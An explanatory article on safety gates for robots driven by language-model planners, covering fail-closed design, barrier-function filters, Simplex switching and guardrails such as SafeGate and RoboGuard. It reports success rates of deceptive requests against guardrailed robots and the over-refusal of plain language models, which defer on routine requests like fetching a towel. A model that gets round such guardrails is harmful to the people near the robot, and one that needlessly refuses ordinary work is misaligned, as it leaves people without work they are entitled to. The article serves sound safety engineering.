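# Blocking safety checks and single points of failure in robot control systems

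## What a blocking safety check is

A blocking safety check is a test that a robot's control system runs on each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The robot moves only if the action passes. The component that runs the test is the safety gate, and the component that proposes the actions is the planner, which is often a language model or another learned model. In the strict form of the design, a missing answer counts as a refusal, so the robot does not move if the gate crashes, times out or returns an error.

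Designers put the gate outside the planner because they cannot rely on the planner to refuse unsafe actions. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that safety training improves a model's typical behaviour but does not stop a bad decision from reaching the motors when the model meets a situation unlike its training. This is a position paper and presents no measurements, but the same reasoning is familiar from older machinery, where a press will not start until its guard door closes, whatever the operator does at the controls.

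### From a spoken command to motion

Suppose a warehouse robot has an arm on a wheeled base, moves at 1.5 m/s, gets its plans from a language model and proposes 10,000 actions a day. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes real machines of this general shape in its technical manual on industrial robots, where a mobile base carries a robot arm from one job to another.

A worker tells the robot to bring a crate from shelf 4 to the packing table. Speech recognition turns the sentence into text. Cameras, a laser scanner and encoders (sensors that measure how far each wheel or joint has turned) supply the positions of the shelf, the crate, the robot and anyone nearby. The planner uses the text and these positions to produce a list of steps: drive to shelf 4, find the crate, grip it, drive to the packing table, set it down. The motion controller, a conventional program, converts each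 step into a rapid stream of speed and position targets for the wheels and joints. The motor drives convert those targets into the electric current that moves the robot.

A designer can put a gate at any of four points along this path, and its position determines what information it can use.

| Where the gate sits | What it receives | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | The words and a description of the scene | A request to throw the crate down to a colleague | A harmless request that the planner turns into a bad plan |
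| Plan | The list of steps and the robot's record of the scene | Setting a crate of solvent beside a heater | A worker who steps into the aisle after the approval |
| Motion command | Speeds, positions, distances to obstacles | An arm swing through the spot where a worker stands | The solvent and the heater, since the movement itself is smooth and hits nothing |
| Motor power | A few on/off signals, such as "scanner field clear" | Any powered movement while someone is in the field | Any danger that depends on what the robot is carrying or why |

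Researchers have recently built gates for the upper end of the path. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks the command itself. A language model lists the hazards the command might involve, and fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it or defer it to a person. The system also checks the plan, because a command that looks safe at first can still lead to an unsafe state while the robot carries it out.

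Plans are easier to check than sentences because each step has definite preconditions. The gate in *SAGE* (2026) compares every step with a list of facts about the scene and repairs the plan if a precondition does not hold. For example, the robot may be about to pick up an object it has not located or place one in a closed container. Across four language models and 38 tasks, the gate stopped 206 such actions before they reached the actuators, though many mistakes of this kind would hurt nobody. On a separate benchmark, the gate made plans more valid but not more correct, so a robot with such a gate could still carry out a valid plan for the wrong goal.

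Kim and colleagues propose a "decision gate" on plans and an "action gate" on motion commands. They explain the need for both with the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter on motion commands can keep the arm from hitting the person but cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in context, while a model that can reason about knives lacks the real-time control needed to prevent a collision. The action gate may slow or redirect a movement when blocking it entirely would be excessive.

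Motor power is the traditional place. As ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* explains, the main standard for safety-related machine controls counts everything from the switch that senses a condition to the contacts that carry power as one safety-related chain. A gate on those contacts has the least information of the four and the widest reach: no command, from any source, can drive a motor that has no current. (An arm without a brake can still fall, and a moving base can still roll.)

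### Gates, monitors and warnings

A gate must approve an action before it starts. For example, the warehouse robot cannot begin its drive to shelf 4 until the gate approves it. A monitor watches an action under way and intervenes if something goes wrong, as the robot's scanner circuit does when it applies the brakes because someone has come too close during the drive. A warning, such as the beeper that sounds when the robot reverses, informs people and leaves the response to them.

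Gates and monitors differ most when they fail. A robot won't start if its gate stops responding, but it will keep running unprotected if its monitor does, unless the designer has added a signal whose absence triggers a stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires this for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

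Many devices do both gating and monitoring. An interlock, for example, makes a machine's operation depend on some condition, such as a closed door. Under the same regulation, the interlock on a movable guard must prevent the machine from starting until the guard closes (gating) and must command a stop whenever the guard opens (monitoring). A mobile robot needs both because conditions can change after the gate approves a drive. A ten-second drive at 1.5 m/s covers 15 metres, and an aisle that was empty at the start may be blocked before the robot reaches the end.

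Warnings rank lowest. OSHA lists flashing lights, signs, whistles and horns as "awareness devices", for use alongside other safeguards. The EU rules accept a warning signal before start-up only where the operator cannot make sure the danger zone is empty and the control system cannot prevent a start with someone inside. Even then, people must have time to get out or to stop the machine from starting. Some gates only warn in practice. arc42, an online guide for software architects, lists as one failure mode of interlocks a check that logs a violation but lets the operation go ahead.

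### Failing closed and failing open

Suppose the robot is waiting at shelf 4 for permission to reach in, and the computer that runs the gate crashes. In a fail-closed design, the arm stays where it is because no permission has arrived. A fail-open design lets the arm reach in anyway. A rule such as "continue if no objection arrives within half a second" is enough to make a design fail-open, and so is an error handler that logs the crash and moves on to the next line of the program.

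When the gate refuses or fails, the robot goes into its safe state, which for this robot means standing still with the brakes on and the gripper closed. The gripper stays closed because the robot could otherwise drop the crate when it loses power, and the EU regulation requires that no piece held by a machine fall when the supply fails. Engineers classify stops by when they cut the power. Standing still is not safe in every situation. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot that freezes while holding a hot pan as a child walks towards it.

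Failing closed protects against missing answers but not wrong ones. If a passing forklift knocks the laser scanner so it points at the ceiling, the scanner reports a clear aisle, the gate approves the drive, and no error appears. This is a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the gate unable to block an unsafe action. The definition follows the international standard IEC 61508. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* summarises the standard's definition: a failure is dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or make it unable to perform its function.

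The opposite error is a nuisance stop, in which the check blocks an action or stops the robot when nothing is unsafe. For example, the scanner registers a loose sheet of plastic wrap hanging from a pallet as a person, and the robot halts. If the gate wrongly blocked 1% of this robot's actions, the warehouse would have 100 such stops a day.

Suppose that the gate can cut motor power only through one relay, an electrically operated switch. If the relay's contacts weld together, current will keep flowing even if the gate rejects every action. The relay is a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone defeats a function of the system. The relay could also stick open, but this would only cause a nuisance stop. The same fault in a door lock that needs current to release would trap people. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, reproduces a note from an ISO technical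 report that a component by itself has only failure modes, which become dangerous, safe or spurious once the component is part of a safety system.

Whether a safety check should block when in doubt depends on the hazard. arc42 gives the example of a firewall, which filters network traffic and should block everything when it fails because the hazard is an intruder, whereas a fire exit should unlock when it fails because the hazard is people being trapped inside. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a US regulation, prohibits any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails.

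Movement is the hazard in most of what the warehouse robot does, so the firewall is usually the right model. But if the arm has pinned a worker against the shelf, backing away is also an action, and a gate that blocks it keeps the worker pinned. A designer has to find such exceptions in the hazard analysis, because the general default is wrong for them.

### Interlocks, accidents and a principle from computer security

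Fail-closed behaviour came to robots from machine guarding. The EU regulation still describes it in terms of guards, requiring that a machine must not start, or must stop, if any component of a guard's interlock is missing or fails.

Early robots killed people where such protection was absent or could be bypassed. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts three of these deaths, including those of Robert Williams and Kenji Urada. In January 1979 Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him. Nobody found his body for half an hour. In 1981 Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went to repair a robot behind a fence that cut the power when unhooked. He climbed over the fence instead, so the power stayed on and the robot's arm killed him.

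The third victim was an American die-cast operator. A robot pinned him against a steel pole in July 1984, and that December NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, issued the alert *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984). The safety rail enclosed two sides of the robot's work area and had an interlocked entry point, and no other device for detecting people was working. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the rail had openings, and co-workers had seen the man go in before. *Working with robots*, by Etherton and Collins, describes another American death inside a guarded area during automatic operation, where an interlocked gate was again meant to be the only way in.

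An interlock on a door detects only whether the door is open, so it misses anyone who gets in another way. Urada and, as far as investigators could tell, the die-cast operator reached the robot without opening an interlocked door. NIOSH therefore recommended backing up interlocked gates with devices that detect people directly, such as motion sensors, floor sensors or light curtains (rows of light beams that sense anyone crossing them). Fences, sensors and keep-out zones have since become normal, and ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was last updated in 2025.

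Computer security has a similar rule for access to files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, lists eight design principles. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it, rather than allow access unless a rule forbids it. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which nobody may ever notice in normal use. Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, an idea security engineers also know through the "reference monitor".

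The argument also applies to robots, with two complications. First, refusing to finish a lift might injure someone, whereas refusing to open a file rarely does. Second, the visibility of mistaken refusals, which Saltzer and Schroeder counted as an advantage, also creates pressure to loosen the check. Warehouse staff notice every nuisance stop but almost none of the unsafe approvals, so nearly all their complaints will be that the gate is too strict. arc42 describes how operators can informally bypass an interlock they find too restrictive, and how the bypass can become permanent without review.

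### One component with power over every action

When every action depends on one component, a failure in that component can block every action or let every action through. If the warehouse robot's gate fails and refuses every action, the robot carries out none of the day's 10,000 actions. If the gate instead approves every action, all 10,000 go ahead, and the failure isn't apparent until the planner proposes something unsafe.

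A very small fault can disable a safety check. The Therac-25 was a 1980s radiotherapy machine whose designers had removed many of the hardware interlocks of earlier models and relied almost entirely on software for safety, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. UT Austin's *Therac++*, a set of lecture slides, explains one of its bugs. The program used a counter to decide whether anything needed checking, and zero meant that nothing did. Each setup test added one to the counter, which had only eight bits, so on every 256th test it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check on the position of the beam equipment. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the machine could switch on a 25 MeV beam with the equipment in the wrong place. The older Therac-20 shared a different software error with the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences,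 according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than coding errors. A blocking safety check can work exactly as specified and still approve placing a solvent beside a heater, because nobody wrote a rule about solvents.

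A blocking safety check can miss unsafe actions or stop safe ones, and fixing one problem often makes the other worse. A stricter rule, or a second check that must also approve each action, will catch more unsafe actions but cause more nuisance stops. An override for busy periods keeps the crates moving but can let unsafe actions through.

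## How the check decides whether an action is safe

A safety gate needs a rule for allowing or blocking each proposed action. The rule may compare a number with a fixed limit, predict where a motion will lead, or interpret what a command means. Each of these methods can catch more hazards than the one before it, but it is also harder to show that its decisions are correct.

### Fixed limits on speed, force and zone

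The warehouse robot's gate could refuse any command to drive faster than 1.5 m/s, grip harder than a set force or go to a destination inside a zone reserved for people. Each test is a single comparison, and an engineer can read the whole rule in a minute. The rule works the same way whether the command comes from a language model or a joystick.

A gate can also reduce an excessive command to the limit, which engineers call clamping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula max(−1, min(1, u)) for a command u with limits of −1 and 1, so 0.4 passes unchanged and 3 becomes 1. The tutorial uses clamping to keep commands within what the actuators can deliver, but the same formula can enforce a safety limit. Clamping works well when a command's only fault is that it is too fast. If the planner outputs 3 m/s because of an error in interpreting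 the scene, making the same movement more slowly is still a mistake, and refusing the command would at least prompt someone to investigate.

Fixed limits fail when every measurement is within its limit but a collision is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the controller can keep following every rule. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the wall. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the gap between these two sets as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

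Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 m from walls, and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. From its full speed of 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.125 m to stop, ignoring the time the check takes. If it is heading for a wall at full speed from one metre away, it satisfies both the speed limit and the distance limit, but it will hit the wall at 0.5 m/s even with the brakes fully on. A keep-out zone of 1.625 m around every wall and rack would prevent this, but it would also close any aisle narrower than 3.25 m, even to a robot moving at 0.1 m/s.

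### Safety filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter lets the limit vary with the robot's situation. It passes a command if the consequences are safe and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe command. Many filters use a control barrier function. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a version with cars in mind. It combines a safety condition and a performance goal in one optimisation problem that the controller solves in real time.

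The designer first chooses a function h of the robot's state x (its position, speed and so on) that is zero or positive wherever the robot may be and negative elsewhere. The state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f describes what happens without a command and B describes the effect of the command u. According to *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), h is a control barrier function if, at every state x,

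sup over allowed u of [∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u)] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The expression in brackets is the rate at which h changes, and "sup" gives the highest rate that any allowed command can achieve. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore allows h to shrink quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all on the boundary. Among the allowed commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², the squared distance from the planner's command u_nom. A robot that starts in the safe region and follows the filter stays there, provided f and B describe its behavior accurately.

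When the robot drives straight at a wall at speed u, its distance d from the wall shrinks at the rate u, and so does h = d − 0.5. With α(h) = αh and α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −u ≥ −(d − 0.5), or u ≤ d − 0.5. The planner's speed command stays at 1.5 m/s.

| Distance from wall | Highest speed the condition allows | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 3.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) |
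| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s (unchanged) |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Once the robot is within two metres, the filter sets its speed. At two metres, the robot is 1.5 m from the half-metre line, and that gap shrinks as 1.5e^(−t), to 0.55 m after one second and 0.20 m after two. The robot approaches the line more and more slowly and never crosses it. Because the filter slows the robot to a standstill instead of refusing the command, the planner needs some other signal that its plan has failed.

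Lowering α reduces the braking required but makes the robot start slowing earlier than necessary. With α = 1, the robot must slow at 1.5 m/s² when the filter first acts, which is more than the assumed brakes can deliver. With α = 0.67, it must slow at only 1 m/s², but it starts slowing 2.75 m from the wall. The problem arises because, in the model, the robot can change speed instantly. Adding the speed v to the state gives a better function for these brakes, h = d − 0.5 − v²/2, which reaches zero at the last point where full braking still stops the robot half a metre from the wall. That point is 1.625 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s and just over half a metre at 0.1 m/s.

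In some situations, no command satisfies all of the filter's conditions. If a worker stands 0.3 m in front of the robot, the simple condition requires the robot to back away at 0.2 m/s or more. If a pallet also stands exactly 0.5 m behind the robot, the same condition applied to the pallet doesn't allow the robot to back up at all. Weak actuators can also leave the filter without a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that tell a designer in advance where a solution exists, but they cover only systems with linear dynamics, which robot arms generally don't have.

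According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty for nonlinear machines with limited motors is finding a suitable h. The filters the paper reviews start from a backup manoeuvre, such as braking in a straight line, and test whether the robot could still carry it out safely. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates one short interval under the planner's control and then the backup manoeuvre. If the whole simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the robot can remain safe, the planner keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the backup manoeuvre starts at once.

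This test can block a safe action. Suppose the robot is rounding the end of a rack. Its planned curve clears the rack, but if it braked in a straight line partway through, it would hit the rack, so shielding stops it at the corner. A related method, gatekeeper, also checks longer stretches of the planned path before the backup begins, and could detect that the robot has room to finish the curve and brake in the open aisle beyond. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the planner proceed in every state where shielding does, and it may do so in others.

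A filter can also learn to estimate risk, which removes the need for a formula for h but also loses the guarantee that the formula provided. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a neural network on simulated runs that included deliberate collisions. Their filter passes a low-risk command, adjusts a moderately risky one and switches control to a recovery program when a collision looks likely. For a simulated arm reaching past an obstacle, the collision rate fell from 70% to zero over 100 runs, but in a large maze it fell only from 65% to 41%.

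### Simplex: switching to a simple trusted controller

The Simplex design either carries out the planner's command unchanged or takes control away from the planner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is hard to verify, a high-assurance controller that may give up performance for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. On the warehouse robot, the high-assurance controller could be a short program that brakes in a straight line.

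*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases the decision module's switching rule on recoverable states, those from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe from then on. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot's state is recoverable only if the robot is at least 1.625 m from the wall. The module checks only at intervals, so it must switch before the robot reaches that distance. A common method adds a margin for the most the robot's state could change between two checks. At ten checks a second, the robot covers 0.15 m between checks, so the module switches 1.775 m from the wall.

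Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with the same logic, which saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The collision-avoidance system then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

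Simplex suits a robot whose planner changes often. Engineers have to verify the trusted controller and the switch, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder when the primary controller becomes more complex. A warehouse could replace its language model without repeating the braking analysis, but would have to repeat it if the floor became oily, since the 1.625 m figure is based on a certain braking force.

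The decision module can also return control once the robot is safe and stable. If it returns control at the same distance at which it took over, the planner's next command may trigger another switch, and the robot will jerk back and forth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in safety filters, called chattering. They criticize Simplex instead for giving the planner only as much freedom as the trusted controller's proven region allows, which leads to needless takeovers when the proof is cautious. Their design for mobile robots switches among several trusted controllers to enlarge that region. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup controller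 with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup.

### Checks on the meaning of a command

These formulas do not include what a crate contains or why someone wants it moved. A check that takes such facts into account has to reach a definite verdict from words and a description of the scene. In several recent designs, a language model translates the situation into formal conditions, and a conventional program applies them.

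*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, applies the idea to constraints that the user states, such as "visit the packing table before the loading dock". It has a language model paraphrase the command 20 times, generates ten logical formulas from each paraphrase and keeps the formula with the most logically equivalent versions. As the planner writes each step, SELP sets the probability of any step that would break the formula to zero, so the planner has to choose another. Wu and colleagues define safety as compliance with the command, so a robot counts as safe if it follows an instruction to visit the packing table and then set solvent down beside a heater.

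RoboGuard, the system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), takes its rules from the robot's designer. The paper uses three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific constraints, such as "never go to region 1". The model does not receive the user's words, which shields it from deceptive requests. A conventional program then tests the robot's plan against the constraints and allows it only if it satisfies them all.

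Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this program never outputs a plan that breaks the constraints. RoboGuard's misses therefore came from constraints that the language model got wrong or never wrote. In some tests, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the proven part of the system had not changed.

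### SafeGate: from a list of hazards to a verdict

SafeGate, the command gate that Obi and colleagues built, divides the work in the same way. Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to put a crate of solvent on the shelf beside the heater. (SafeGate's own library covers homes, so assume that someone has extended it to warehouses.)

A language model first receives the command, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and descriptions of the scene and the robot's abilities. It checks the task itself, the place and the person's circumstances for hazards, in each case considering physical injury, psychological harm, demands beyond the robot's abilities and dangerous after-effects. For each hazard, it records how severe the harm would be, whether anything can prevent it and how confident the model is. It also lists missing information and marks the critical gaps. For the solvent, it should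 report a fire hazard that persists after the robot has left.

The system then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for flammable liquids might say "keep [liquid] at least 2 m from [heat source]", and the system fills in the solvent and the heater. It flags any hazard that has no template.

A fixed cascade of rules produces the verdict. The program goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies.

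| Condition | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent | Reject | Throwing a knife at a person |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask | Carrying a drum whose lid may not seal |
| A hazard with no template | Defer until someone adds a template | Moving a swollen battery, if no template covers batteries |
| A critical piece of information is missing | Defer and ask | Delivering a bottle with unknown contents |
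| A possible critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Defer and ask | Driving past a shape that may be a crouching person |
| None of the above | Authorise | Bringing an empty box |

If the robot can prevent the fire by using the far end of the shelf, the solvent command may pass with a contract attached. The contract contains the conditions from the matched templates. Some must hold throughout, such as the 2 m distance, and others must hold before a particular action, such as a closed gripper before a lift. Others stop the robot if they become true, such as a person standing in its path. The planner writes its plan under these conditions, and a program simulates the plan and rejects the task if repeated repairs fail. During execution, a monitor checks the contract before and after every action. After any violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions.

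The last rule in the cascade authorises every command that triggers none of the others. If the language model does not list the heater as a fire hazard, the other rules have no fire hazard to act on, and the command passes. The monitor also never measures the distance to the heater, because the contract contains conditions only for hazards that the model listed. A wrong label can have the same effect. If the model lists an unpreventable fire but rates it moderate, the first rule no longer applies.

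The cascade is deterministic, as Obi and colleagues say, in that the same hazard report always leads to the same verdict. But a language model writes the report, and it may produce a different one on another run or omit the same hazard every time. SafeGate blocks a command if the model lists a hazard that has no template, but lets the command through if the model omits that hazard. A stricter gate could authorise only types of command that people had reviewed beforehand, but it would also block harmless commands of every other type.

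### Results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues compared five gates on 230 written commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard used the language model GPT-4o. The other two gates were language models used on their own, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to give a verdict.

| Gate | Safe commands approved | Unsafe commands approved | Ambiguous commands deferred |
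|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate approved 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, though with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be a few per cent. It did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to defer and ask for more information. Based on the reported percentages, it deferred 13 of the 46 ambiguous commands and gave a definite verdict on the other 33. Still, of the 21 commands SafeGate deferred in total, SELP authorised 16 and RoboGuard 15.

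RoboGuard's miss rate of 39% is far above the figures in its own paper. Ravichandran and colleagues tested deceptive requests that succeeded 92.3% of the time against the unprotected robot and 2.3% of the time with RoboGuard. The highest success rate against RoboGuard was 5.2%, for an attacker with access to its internal state.

The two tests used very different commands. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful behaviours, including driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and worded each in ten ways. RoboGuard's three rules cover most of these directly. Obi and colleagues also considered commands given without harmful intent, where the danger comes from missing information, an unlucky combination of object and place, or the condition of the room after the robot finishes. In a separate simulation of 30 such scenarios, RoboGuard approved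 28 and SafeGate approved none.

The tests also measured different things. In its own paper, RoboGuard checked plans against a map that the robot kept updating, and it could add a constraint when a person appeared. It had to judge each of the 230 commands from a single description of the scene. Its own paper also counts harmful requests that the whole robot carried out, so a request that the planner refused counts as a success. The comparison with SafeGate counts only what the gate approved.

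Each system did best in the test that its own developers designed. Obi and colleagues wrote SafeGate's first templates, assembled the commands and set up the rival systems, which may have unintentionally favoured SafeGate. A warehouse can't assume that RoboGuard's miss rate on its own floor would be either 2.3% or 39%, so it would need to test the gate on the commands its workers give.

### Misses and needless refusals

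The miss rate counts only unsafe actions, so a gate that refuses everything has a perfect miss rate but makes the robot useless. Like SafeGate, the two plain language models approved no unsafe commands, but GPT-4o approved only 43 of the 83 safe commands and Gemini only 10. They often deferred on routine requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf.

The warehouse robot's gate checks 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them safe. If it blocked safe actions at SafeGate's rate, it would block about 720 a day, compared with about 4,800 at GPT-4o's rate and 8,800 at Gemini's. Even 720 is probably too many for a busy warehouse. At SELP's rates, the gate would block about 1,450 safe actions a day. If ten of the day's actions were unsafe, it would also approve two or three of those.

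Moving a threshold can often reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In SafeGate, for example, raising the severity at which an unpreventable hazard leads to rejection would let through more safe commands and more unsafe ones. A difference in thresholds cannot explain why RoboGuard approved fewer safe commands than SELP and also more unsafe ones. RoboGuard's rules often blocked the wrong commands in this set, so it would need better rules rather than stricter ones. All five gates ran on language models that have since been replaced, so the percentages may not hold for newer versions.

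### Separate gates for plans and for motion

Kim and colleagues' system has two gates, one for plans and one for motion commands. They call it modular because engineers can test and replace each gate separately. A gate on plans can take time to work out what a command means, but its approval may become outdated if a wheel slips, the robot's estimate of its own position drifts, or the arm touches something that was not in the plan. A gate on motion can react to these events, but it depends on unsafe regions defined in advance and cannot recognise a mistaken task or a harmful intention.

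One alternative is to train a single network to make both judgements. Kim and colleagues object that recordings of real robots rarely contain catastrophic failures, so the network would learn least about the most important cases. They also expect it to become less reliable as tasks and safety requirements change. Both objections are reasonable, but the paper does not test them against a working example.

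*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers simulated evidence that approving actions in advance is not enough. Over 1,000 randomised trials, the paper's own system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before execution, and other designs, including one modelled on RoboGuard, did about as well. But the designs that checked only beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the one that kept monitoring detected 61.3%. That figure is weak evidence of how real sensors would perform, because the researchers had set the simulated detectors to catch about 60% on average. The zeros are more informative, because a check that runs only before execution cannot detect violations that arise later.

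If two gates each block 5% of safe actions, independently of each other, together they block almost 10%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gates should coordinate instead of each applying its strictest rule. Their household robot freezes with the hot pan because its plan gate applies a fixed rule against hot objects near children. They propose that the system instead turn the hazard into a distance that the motion gate can enforce, such as 1.0 m from the child rather than the 0.3 m that is enough to avoid a collision. If the motion gate can keep that distance, the robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away. Otherwise, the plan gate rejects the plan or asks a person.

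Separate gates help less when they share a source of error. Kim and colleagues concede that a guardrail and a planner may make the same mistakes if both use large pretrained models with overlapping training data. Both gates may also rely on the same map of the scene, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate one. If the warehouse robot's camera misreads the solvent's label as water, the plan gate will approve putting the crate beside a heater, and the motion gate will approve the movement because it is smooth and hits nothing.

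## How long the check takes and how far things move meanwhile

A slow safety gate keeps the warehouse robot waiting when it is standing still and lets it travel farther before responding when it is moving. If the robot waits for permission before each of its 10,000 daily actions, a 0.1 s check adds 17 minutes of waiting a day, and a 2 s check adds more than five and a half hours. That is a lot of lost working time, but a robot waiting with its brakes on rarely hurts anyone. A slow response is more dangerous if a person steps into the aisle during a drive, because the robot and the person keep approaching each other until the robot stops.

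### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, turns this delay into a distance. ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as a sum of six terms:

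S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person and the warehouse robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.5 s to brake to a standstill. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 s with one that is 2 s longer.

| Term | Meaning | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 2.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m | 1.6 × 2.6 = 4.16 m |
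| S_r | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m | 1.5 × 2.1 = 3.15 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot travels while braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 m | 0.375 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Extra | Extra |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Extra | Extra |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Extra | Extra |
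| Total before the extras | | About 1.5 m | About 7.7 m |

The factor of ½ appears because a robot that brakes steadily averages half its initial speed while stopping. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification and splits the reaction time into one part for the sensor and one for the control system. It puts the robot's position error at about 0.1 mm, small enough to ignore. The allowance C can be much larger. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives it as 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres, so a 30 mm curtain adds 128 mm.

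The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, assumes the same speed for three-dimensional detection zones. ISO 13855's basic formula multiplies the person's speed by the total stopping time and adds C. This works for a machine that stays in one place, but for the warehouse robot it would give 0.96 m and leave out the half metre the robot itself covers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out the same problem for a humanoid that can walk towards its own light curtain, and adds the humanoid's speed to the person's.

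Braking time matters as well, because the person keeps walking while the robot slows down. The earlier wall example used weaker brakes, which slowed the robot by only 1 m/s every second. With those brakes, the robot here would need 1.5 s to stop, and the distance would rise from 1.5 m to 3.8 m.

An engineer can also rearrange the formula to find how fast the robot may move at a given distance from a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the rearranged equation. With a 0.1 s reaction time and no allowances, the warehouse robot may move at about 1.0 m/s when a person is a metre away. With a 2.1 s reaction time, it must stand still whenever anyone is within 3.4 m, and even at 4 m it may move at only 0.24 m/s.

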